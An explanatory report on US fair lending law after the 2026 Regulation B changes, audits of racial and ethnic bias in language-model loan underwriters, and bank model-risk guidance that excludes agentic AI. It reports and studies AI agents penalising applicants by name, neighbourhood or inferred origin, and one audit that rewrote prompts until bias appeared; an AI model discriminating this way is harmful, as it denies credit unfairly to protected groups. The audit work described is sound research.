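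Opponents of the CFPB's proposal told the agency that disparate impact liability matters most for automated models, because intent is so hard to prove. The agency responded that such liability may burden AI developers and hinder models that would expand access to credit. It also worries that lenders will consider race to avoid disparities, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. Opponents said the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this.

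Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, says the Supreme Court's conservative majority "may well" accept it.

### What an agent may tell people who haven't applied

ECOA protects applicants, so a lender could evade it by discouraging people from applying. Regulation B therefore forbids such discouragement too. Until July 2026, the commentary applied this ban to "acts or practices" as well as statements, and the test was whether they would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying.

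The new version of the rule against discouraging applicants covers only spoken or written words and images. A lender breaks the rule only if it directs them at applicants or prospective applicants and knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people outside the intended audience.

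The text of the revised ban is broader than the CFPB's online summary, which describes the ban as focusing on "statements of intent to discriminate". Some industry commenters wanted the ban to cover only statements that a lender knew would discourage people, but the agency refused, writing that a lender "cannot feign ignorance of the statement's effect". This matters for chat agents because they may send messages that nobody at the lender has seen. A lender that stores its agent's conversations but never reads them would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know about a message the agent sends regularly.

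Two of the commentary's examples of unlawful discouragement apply readily to chat agents. One is telling a man who says he is retired that he shouldn't bother to apply. An agent that has learned to treat pensioners as poor credit risks could easily write something similar. The other is an interview script that discourages people on a prohibited basis, and a lender's standing instructions to its agent are a kind of script. However, an agent may advise a home buyer to look up a neighbourhood's crime statistics, because the new commentary lists that advice as lawful.

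The larger gap is conduct that can't be detected from any single message. Suppose an agent sends most people a link to the application form but asks those with certain surnames a dozen questions first, and many of them give up. No message expresses a preference, so the discouragement rule probably doesn't apply, and the people who gave up may never have become applicants. NCLC notes that older federal civil rights statutes, the Fair Housing Act and state laws can still cover some of this conduct, but the older civil rights statutes require proof of intent.

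### Where disparate impact is still unlawful

The Fair Housing Act covers loans for housing and any loan secured by a home, but not the photographer's wedding loan. If she had wanted the same $15,000 for a new roof, she could have brought a disparate impact claim under federal law. The Act also protects a somewhat different list of characteristics, which includes disability and having children but not age or marital status. An older applicant therefore can't use it to challenge a practice that hurts older borrowers.

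A Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulation sets out the three-step test for housing cases. HUD proposed to repeal it on January 14, 2026, and the repeal was still a proposal when NCLC described it around the middle of the year. Repeal would make these cases less predictable, because courts would have to work out the details of the test themselves. It wouldn't abolish disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held that the Act itself allows them, and only Congress or the Court can change that.

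For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the main alternative is state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects.

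These laws also apply to national banks. In a 2009 case about New York's fair lending law, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce such a law, though the state can't examine the bank as a supervisor would. Executive Order 14281 directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so enforcement of those rules may face challenges too.

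Applicants can also still sue under ECOA. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have to interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading, so a judge could hold that ECOA covers disparate impact despite the new regulation.

Even then, the plaintiff might lose, because ECOA's good-faith protection also covers lenders that follow an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender would invoke that protection for any loan it declined after July 21, 2026. Plaintiffs could reply that the new regulation only removes a ground for liability and doesn't tell lenders to do anything, so lenders can't claim to have followed it. Neither argument is clearly right. The defence is weaker for earlier refusals, which applicants generally have five years to challenge.

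### The lawsuits against the rule

The first challenge to the rule is in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, and that the CFPB skipped required steps and failed to answer important comments. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination and could lose business if lenders stop testing.

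They filed on May 27, 2026, but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Their next brief is due on December 22 and the CFPB's last one on January 12, 2027. The court is unlikely to rule before then, and the losing side will probably appeal.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The suit challenges the same changes as the first, including new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders could face conflicting rulings from the two courts until a higher court settles the matter.

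### The Earnest settlement

A state can act against a lending model. Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection law as well as ECOA in its $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, the student lender whose model used the default rates of applicants' colleges.

The attorney general objected to the college variable's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants and to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its staff's arbitrary past decisions, had not tested the models for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for its decisions. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

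The company agreed to set up a governance system for its models, with written policies, staff responsible for oversight, regular fair lending tests and reports to the attorney general. Those continuing duties would probably matter more to most lenders than the payment.

A college's default rate is a neutral criterion, and Massachusetts's case against Earnest didn't depend on the company having chosen it to keep out Black borrowers. Under the new Regulation B, the CFPB would have to show that intent to challenge the criterion, but Massachusetts could still challenge it under its own law.

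An underwriting agent might see a college's name on a CV, associate it with unpaid loans because of something in its training text, and treat the applicant as riskier. The lender might not know this had happened and, unlike Earnest, would have no variable to remove.

### When an agent infers ethnicity by itself

Suppose the photographer's lender never told the agent to consider where she comes from, but the agent inferred it from her surname and the transfers to her relatives. Whether that is disparate treatment depends on what the agent did with the inference.

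The clearest case is one in which the agent's log says that an applicant is probably from the Philippines and might leave the country without repaying. The lender could argue that discrimination requires intent, that software has no intent, and that no employee intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court has described disparate impact laws as concerned with consequences and "not just" with "the mindset of actors", and a court that limits ECOA to intentional discrimination might well ask whose mindset counts when an AI agent makes the decision.

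That argument should probably fail. The new comment requires intent for neutral criteria, and national origin isn't one. The commentary on scoring systems forbids using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, and makes no exception for a developer who included one by accident. The regulators also took the view in their 1994 joint statement that disparate treatment doesn't require prejudice or a conscious wish to discriminate. A lender that lets an agent make its decisions has adopted the agent's basis for making them. Otherwise it could escape liability for disparate treatment by not supervising its software.

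Suppose instead that her origin never appears in the log, but the agent asks for a tax return more often when the lender puts a Filipino surname on the same file. The surname has no bearing on her income, so this is good evidence of disparate treatment. The lender could say that the agent was reacting to an unusual word rather than to ethnicity, and could test this by trying several names of each origin, including rare English ones.

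The hardest case is an agent that asks for a tax return from any applicant who sends money abroad. If it counts the transfers only as money the applicant can't use for repayments, it is applying a neutral criterion and could be challenged only with a disparate impact claim. But it might be treating the transfers as a sign that the applicant is an immigrant. The lender could test this by changing the recipient to a relative in Ohio and keeping the amounts the same. If the agent then stopped asking for the return, the applicant's spending wasn't what prompted the request. There might be an innocent reason to treat foreign transfers differently, but the lender would have to say what it was.

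If such a test shows the lender that surnames affect the agent's decisions and the lender carries on regardless, it will have trouble denying intent. Knowing that a neutral criterion hurts a group may not be enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about the Constitution, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A court that applied the same standard to ECOA would let the lender keep a profitable criterion that it knew hurt immigrants.

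The risk that test results will be used in a lawsuit could discourage lenders from testing for discrimination. ECOA partly removes this risk by keeping the results of some voluntary tests out of lawsuits, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending in pretend applicants, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. Running invented loan files with different surnames through an AI agent seems to qualify.

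### Identifying the practice when every file is different

In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs who bring disparate impact claims to identify the practice that causes the disparity, partly to protect defendants from liability for disparities they didn't create. With a scoring model, a plaintiff can point to a variable or a cut-off. This may be harder with an AI agent, which may ask one freelancer for a tax return, accept bank deposits as proof of income from another and call a client of a third.

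Employment law has dealt with a similar problem, because managers also decide case by case. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court allowed disparate impact claims against subjective decisions. But in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions. Wal-Mart's policy left those decisions to thousands of local managers, and the women hadn't shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way.

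Unlike Wal-Mart's managers, an underwriting agent handles every file with the same language model and the same instructions, which helps plaintiffs. Its steps vary around tendencies that a lender can measure, such as how often it asks people with foreign transfers for a tax return. Such a tendency seems as much a practice as a written rule that produces the same pattern. The lender chose the model, wrote the instructions and left "stable, verified income" undefined, which counts against the objection that a tendency nobody chose isn't a policy.

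That undefined phrase could also count as the practice. In the 2010s the CFPB brought ECOA cases against car lenders that let dealers raise borrowers' interest rates at their own discretion. It treated the policy of allowing that discretion as the practice, so it didn't have to show why each dealer had charged what it did. Industry groups considered those cases an abuse of disparate impact, and one commenter cited them in support of the 2026 rule.

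A plaintiff might also challenge the agent's whole process at once. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows this in employment cases when the parts of a decision can't be separated for analysis. The old commentary on Regulation B referred to that Act's burdens of proof, but it is less clear that a court would apply this provision to credit. A lender with good logs could also defeat the challenge by showing that the parts can be separated, though the logs might then reveal which step caused the disparity.

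Changes to the agent complicate all of these approaches. If the vendor replaced the language model in March, figures for the whole year would mix the tendencies of two models, and the lender could say that the practice the plaintiff is challenging no longer exists. That might limit what a court orders the lender to change, but it wouldn't excuse the earlier refusals. The plaintiff would need to know which version handled which files, and the lender can keep that information to itself until a court orders it to share.

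## Whether language-model underwriters treat groups differently

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models treat different groups of loan applicants. Some tests found heavy penalties for Black applicants, some found no gap, and a few recent ones found small penalties for white applicants. The results depend a good deal on how each test signals race and which models it uses.

### Comparing approval rates

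Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants. Dividing 48 by 60 gives an approval ratio of 0.80, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold that lenders often borrow from US employment regulators, who treat a lower ratio as a warning sign in hiring.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error. The standard error of the 12-point gap is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.7 to 16.3 points. The interval for the ratio is about 0.74 to 0.87. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the lender can't tell whether its long-run ratio is above or below 0.80. With 100 applicants in each group, the ratio's interval would run from 0.62 to 1.04, and the lender couldn't rule out equal approval rates.

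The ratio, whether low or near 1, doesn't prove whether the lender treated similar people alike, because the two groups may differ in income, debts or credit history. It also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or denials. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023, US lenders declined 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for one common type of home purchase loan. If everyone else counts as approved, the approval ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test even though lenders declined Black applicants almost three times as often.

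Calculating any of these figures requires knowing each applicant's group. Mortgage lenders ask applicants about race for federal reporting, but Regulation B generally bars other lenders from asking, so those lenders estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where she lives. Suppose half the people with her surname are Black and half are white, and her census area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that she is Black is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

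Random errors in these estimates make a gap in approval rates look smaller than it is. If one in five people labelled as belonging to each group really belongs to the other, true approval rates of 60% and 48% appear as 57.6% and 50.4%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rises from 0.80 to 0.875. Other errors can make the gap look larger. For example, the method tends to label Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If they have higher incomes than other Black applicants, leaving them out lowers the approval rate of the group labelled Black.

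### Comparing similar applicants

A regression compares applicants of different groups who have the same credit score, debts, income and loan size. Any remaining gap between the groups might reflect discrimination or a risk factor missing from the data.

Agents create the opposite problem, because the agent may have produced some of the data. Suppose the photographer's lender runs an agent that accepts average deposits as income for most freelancers but uses the tax return for those who send money abroad. The tax return usually gives a lower income, so their recorded debt-to-income ratios would be higher. A regression that controlled for those ratios would attribute any difference in lending decisions to debt and show no disparity. An analyst should control for what the applicant submitted, not for figures the agent calculated.

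A matched test avoids both problems by submitting the same application twice and changing only the protected trait or a signal of it. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains that investigators have long tested for housing discrimination similarly, by sending out pairs of similar home seekers who differ in, say, race. The method suits language models because a model can process the second application with no record of the first.

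Matched tests also have problems. A name suggests social class as well as race, and Morla and colleagues found that models picked up both. The model's answers may also vary between runs of the same file. If a researcher tries six names and compares the highest score with the lowest, the gap will average about 2.25 times the average difference between two runs of the same file, even if names have no effect, because six random numbers tend to spread out further than two. Morla and colleagues report that they mistook this effect for a disparity in an earlier draft of their paper.

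### The 2024 mortgage experiment

The best-known matched test of language models dates from April 2024. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, pairing each of two stated races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

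GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application described the borrower as Black, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The researchers estimate that lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect on approval. The approval gap was larger for riskier loans, reaching 13.3 percentage points for applicants whose credit scores were one standard deviation below the mean.

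The team repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most approved them less often. Meta's Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could differ little by race. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, often because it declined to make a recommendation when the file stated the applicant's race.

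A lender would have no reason to state an applicant's race in the prompt, so the tests with weaker signals of race are more relevant to practice. When Bowen and colleagues used names that most Americans associate with one race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 0.10 points. When they used cities with many or few Black residents, the rate gap was 0.06 points and approvals didn't differ significantly.

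Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) also ran GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, and report the results in slides with the same title. With race left out, the model's rates for Black borrowers were 0.055 points higher after controls for risk, which is indistinguishable from zero. With race included, the gap was 0.43 points, so most of it came from telling the model the borrower's race. The slides also report similar delinquency for Black and white borrowers, but only about 10% of borrowers were delinquent and the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the sample is too small to show that the groups were equally risky.

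These figures are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their models several times, though anyone can still download and run the Llama models.

### Replications, null results and reversals

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere, all available in July 2024, on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the file stated race along with full financial details, all five charged Black applicants 0.05 to 0.32 points more. When race was signaled by a degree from Howard University or Brigham Young University instead, the gaps were 0.01 to 0.16 points. Three of the five exceeded the 0.065-point gap that an earlier study found in human lending. The comparison is loose because the two universities differ in religion as well as race, and the human figure comes from a regression on real loans.

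The largest recent audit found much bigger gaps. Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs from real applications that lenders had declined. The two versions in each pair had the same finances, but one placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with many minority residents and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. Llama 3.1 8B's decline rate was on average 12 percentage points higher for the minority-neighbourhood versions. The gap reached 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model declined 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the mostly white ones. The average gap was 8.8 points for a finance-tuned version of Llama, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and almost zero for Mistral 7B.

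The reasons for denial differed too, even when a model declined both versions. Llama 3.1 cited inadequate collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions in New York and 25.4% of the white ones, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both. The finance-tuned model cited poor credit history more often for several minority neighbourhoods, although the files contained no credit history. Mistral cited the catch-all "other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions in New York and 7.7% of the white ones, a difference that a lender checking only its approval rates would have missed.

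In contrast, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no approval gap. Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and repeated the main tests on two other open models. Inside the models, the difference between the representations of Black and white names grew from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified that difference by as much as 40 times and fed it back in, nearly all decisions were reversed in some conditions. Because the amplification was so strong, this doesn't show that the difference affects ordinary decisions, but the models clearly retain the information. The researchers also had another language model rewrite the prompt, without asking for bias outright, until a bias against Black names appeared.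 A lender that passes such a test should therefore repeat it whenever it rewrites its agent's instructions.

All three 2026 audits discussed so far tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results conflict. It penalised minority neighbourhoods heavily in Agarwal and colleagues' test, but Tripathy and Buckmann report that their main findings also held for it, and Morla and colleagues found no consistent pattern by name in its lending decisions. The difference most likely comes from the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues gave the model the neighbourhood's minority percentage as a number and no credit score, so it had a conspicuous racial signal and little other information. They acknowledge that the missing financial data may have inflated the gaps. A lender wouldn't normally supply the minority percentage, but an agent that can search the web might find it.

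Some newer results show bias in the opposite direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,490 loan applications and found that its approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for ethnic minority applicants. The model's reasoning mentioned ethnicity as a factor only 1.7% of the time. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) included a $10,000 personal loan among its tasks and stated the applicant's race, gender, age, citizenship and education in the prompt. Morla and colleagues found that white men's names scored lowest in four of their hiring tests, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, but found no significant difference in lending. ECOA also protects white applicants, so a lender can't treat such a result as harmless.

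The older tests that state race show the clearest penalties for Black applicants, while tests that use names mostly show small gaps or none. But the evidence on current models is thin. The 2026 audits mostly test open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect them, but lenders who want a capable agent would probably choose a larger model. Morla and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku in mid-2026, but with only 12 loan profiles they could easily have missed a small effect.

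### What happens before the decision

An agent can treat applicants differently before it approves or declines anyone. It can infer traits from a name, church payments on a bank statement or writing style. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions shifted when applicants wrote casually or made mistakes in English. That could hurt immigrants even if the model didn't use their national origin.

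Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the agent asks 500 of the first group and 200 of the second for an extra document. A quarter of those asked give up, leaving 875 and 950 applicants. If the agent then approves 60% of each group, the ratio of approval rates among completed applications is 1.00. But among everyone who applied, 52.5% of the first group and 57% of the second got a loan, a ratio of 0.92. The first group's remaining applicants were also more likely to have had to supply the extra document.

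*Beyond Outcome Gaps* offers some evidence of different treatment in a simulated loan committee, using 24,000 cases run on three 2026 models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Approval gaps between majority and minority applicants were at most 3.7 percentage points and went in both directions, but the agents favored investigating minority applicants slightly more often in every configuration, by up to 3.2 points. The difference was much larger for people who had been laid off, at up to 14.3 points. The paper doesn't test whether these differences are statistically significant, and the smallest are close to zero.

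Morla and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models requested more information about applicants with different names. In both studies, the agents only listed what to check; no tool fetched anything, and no applicant had to reply. Agents with working tools could behave differently, since an early request changes what they read later.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) simulated credit scoring and found that some multi-agent systems were slightly less biased than their component models, but many were significantly and unpredictably more biased. A lender therefore can't determine how biased such a system is by testing its language models individually.

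These audits also used fixed prompts instead of conversations, so they can't show whether an agent is friendlier to some applicants or tries harder to keep them. An agent might send one person three reminders about a missing pay stub and close another's file after one. A lender could check for this by using its logs to compare groups by number of documents requested, number of reminders sent, time to a decision and share of applicants who withdrew. It could measure tone by having software play applicants who give identical answers under different names, then asking people who can't see the names to rate the agent's replies.

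### Whether instructions or redaction help

Telling the model to be fair sometimes reduces the gaps between groups. When Bowen and colleagues added a short instruction to "use no bias", GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest-rate gap fell by 60%. An instruction to comply with fair lending law reduced the two gaps by about 70% and 30%, respectively.

Later tests are less encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions on four models, and none helped consistently. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. An instruction to comply with ECOA increased Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Under at least some of the instructions, all four models also became more likely to give "other" as the reason for denying minority-neighbourhood applications,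 which would leave applicants with a vaguer explanation. However, the researchers didn't use the chat format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions only mask bias. They instead adjusted the models' internal computations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the gap by a third on average and by up to 70%. A lender that rents a closed model can't make this kind of adjustment.

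More specific instructions may work better than general ones. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* tested rules that took effect only when a hiring agent's reasoning showed a particular fault, such as treating missing information as suspicious. These rules reduced the paper's overall measure of unfairness by 72.3% and changed the share of candidates hired by less than 2 percentage points. They were less effective at stopping agents from treating a candidate's background as a sign of ability. The researchers didn't test the rules on loans.

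Redaction (removing information before the model sees it) has better evidence, at least for obvious signals. In Bowen and colleagues' test on real loans, leaving out race removed nearly all of the gap that remained after controls for risk. But those files contained only six numbers, such as income and credit score, along with a few standard loan terms and a state. The photographer's file includes her name on every page, payments to her church and transfers to relatives. The agent doesn't need her name to calculate income, so her lender could replace it with a code. The lender could also use ordinary software to reduce her bank statements to monthly totals. Each step removes possible signals, but also some of the detail that made an agent useful.

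### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative to a scoring model by retraining it many times with different variables and settings, then comparing each version's accuracy and disparity on files held back from training. Suppose the current model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 78% of the time, and its approval ratio is 0.80. One of 200 new versions drops a variable, ranks 77.5% of those pairs correctly, and has a ratio of 0.87. The lender should check that version on fresh files, because the best result out of 200 is probably partly luck.

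Whether a half-point loss of accuracy is acceptable is a matter of judgement. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several working rules. Some allow an alternative whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, or within its margin of error. Others allow any alternative that outperforms an older model the lender once used. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proposes formal definitions but leaves it to legal scholars to define what makes an alternative "reasonable".

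A lender also has to decide when to stop looking for a less discriminatory model, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the lender keep training models only while it can expect a large enough improvement from the next one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists. Selective labels are a common problem in lending because a lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

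With an agent, the lender would mostly vary things other than the scoring model. It could define "stable, verified income" in the instructions, withhold payee names on bank statements, or let ordinary software decide when to request a tax return. It could also try another base model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, recommends comparing different families of model as a low-effort first step, and the audits suggest this could matter a lot. On the same files and prompt, Llama 3.1 had an average gap of 12 points and Mistral had less than 1, though Mistral's stated reasons were no fairer.

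Combining four sets of instructions, three levels of redaction and three base models gives 36 agents to test. Running each agent five times on each of 1,000 files, to average out random variation, would take 180,000 runs.

A more serious obstacle is that old files contain only the documents the old agent requested. If a new version requests a tax return from someone whose deposits the old one accepted, the file won't contain it. The lender could invent the missing documents, or ask a sample of new applicants for every document any version might request and run all the versions on those complete files. The second option gives better evidence but burdens real people, so the lender should choose the sample at random.

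The search would be even harder for outsiders. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward methods need the trained model or much of its training data, and that methods needing neither generally assume a few simple inputs, whereas generative AI handles text. A plaintiff could still propose a specific change to an agent's instructions, but would need access to the lender's files and agent to show that the change worked.

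### Whether human underwriters do better

Even if an agent's decisions show a disparity, it could be smaller than the disparity in the decisions they replace. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

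In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential application data and reached a milder conclusion about human lenders. Differences in credit scores, debt and other risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. If human bias in mortgage approvals is that small, an AI agent can do little to reduce it but could make it much worse. This may be less true of other loans, for which lenders collect no data on race, so researchers can't check as easily.

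The automated systems in these studies were also conventional, and those that Bhutta and colleagues examined had no access to applicants' race. An agent that reads names and bank statements can pick up clues to race unless the lender redacts the file. The nearest direct comparison is Bowen and colleagues' test on real loans. After controls for risk, Black borrowers' rates were 0.033 percentage points higher from human lenders and 0.055 points higher from GPT-4 Turbo without race in the file. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero, which suggests that human lenders and GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now obsolete, treated Black borrowers about the same.

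A randomised trial would give a much better answer. A mortgage lender could assign applications at random to an agent or to human underwriters, then compare the racial gaps in document requests, withdrawals, approvals, interest rates and later repayment. The lender already collects applicants' race for federal reporting, so it wouldn't have to guess it. It could also approve a small random sample of the applications that the agent and the human underwriters narrowly rejected, to learn whether either was turning away people who would have repaid.

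The trial would need about 28,000 applications, 7,000 for each combination of group and underwriter. A standard calculation gives that number for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between the agent's racial gap in approval rates and the human underwriters' gap, when approval rates are near 90%. The biggest mortgage lenders receive that many applications in months, but they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

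## What bank supervisors ask of models and of agents

Bank supervisors can ask to see test results that a lender would never publish. They have questioned banks about their models for decades, mostly because a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. Since April 2026, their guidance on model risk has covered scoring models but not agents.

### The 2011 guidance

In the 2011 guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to build each model for a stated purpose, using suitable data, and to have people who had not built it check that it worked. They also asked for board oversight, written policies, a list of every model in use and regular internal audits.

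Validation has three components, which the agencies kept in 2026. "Conceptual soundness" concerns the model's design. At the photographer's lender, validators might ask whether a scoring model built mostly on salaried borrowers suits freelancers. "Outcomes analysis" compares predictions with results. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 6% chance of default, about 60 should default. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 75, so 90 defaults would mean something was wrong. "Ongoing monitoring" repeats these checks as customers, products and the economy change.

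A validator is unlikely to find many problems in a model if their bonus depends on its launch date. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies' 2011 guidance covered in detail separate reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers.

The 2011 guidance also covered overrides, which are decisions that go against a model's output. The agent's decision to decline the photographer is close to an override, because the scoring model had passed her. A bank that analysed its overrides and found many like hers would have to ask whether the model was too lenient or the agent too strict.

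All of this was formally advice, but according to Davis Polk, another law firm, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. Orrick says it drove heavy spending on validation cycles and documentation. Some small banks apparently thought it required more than it did. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, mentions an earlier clarification that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

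### What the agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The complexity requirement is new, and the agencies dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories. They also excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software that isn't based on any of these theories.

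In 2026 the agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 definition covered the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, while the new one covers only "adverse financial consequences". If a model turns down a creditworthy applicant, the bank loses only the profit on her loan, unless she sues. The agencies wrote both definitions to protect banks, but the older one could more easily cover other kinds of harm.

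The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick puts the old threshold at $1 billion, a figure that comes from the letter in which the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, finds no threshold in the 2011 text itself. Many of the banks that lend through online companies are far below $30 billion. The agencies say the new guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or activities outside traditional community banking. A small bank that makes loans nationwide using a partner's model seems to fit both descriptions.

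The agencies write that not following the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The legal change was smaller than it sounds, because a separate OCC rule already barred examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance. That rule does let examiners cite guidance as an example of sound conduct.

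The agencies have also dropped much of the detail. Orrick lists override analysis among the topics they no longer discuss. The agencies now consider the rigour of a validation more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. That is sensible for a small bank with two people who understand the model, but it makes it easier for a large bank to let developers check their own work.

In another footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are so new. They left each bank to determine, through its risk management, suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other AI models, including machine-learning scoring models.

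The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on both soundness and compliance. The general principles of the 2026 guidance still apply to credit scores, but it doesn't cover discrimination or adverse action notices. Regulation B's conditions for a statistically sound scoring system still include some of the practices in the 1997 guidance, so a bank whose model uses applicants' ages must keep validating it regardless of supervisory guidance.

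### Where the line falls in one application

Suppose the photographer's lender is a national bank with $50 billion in assets. The 2026 guidance divides her application like this:

| Step | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The agent decides to ask for a tax return and uses the income on it | No, because this is agentic AI |
| The scoring model returns a 6% probability of default | Yes |
| Her debt payments, divided by her income, come to 46% | No, because this is simple arithmetic |
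| The bank's policy caps that ratio at 40% | No, because this is a fixed rule |
| The agent drafts the letter | No, because this is generative AI |

The only step covered is the one she passed.

In practice the line is less clear, because the agent supplies some of the scoring model's inputs. In the invented case, the agent called the model before it had seen the tax return. If it had waited and entered an income of $41,000 instead of $60,000, the model might have returned 9%, above the 8% cut-off. The model would have worked as designed both times. The Federal Reserve text lists the quality of a model's inputs among the sources of its risk, and warns that even a sound model is risky if a bank misapplies it. So the people who validate the scoring model have good grounds to ask how the agent arrives at an income figure, but weaker grounds to ask why it requests tax returns from some freelancers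 and not others, if the request comes after the score.

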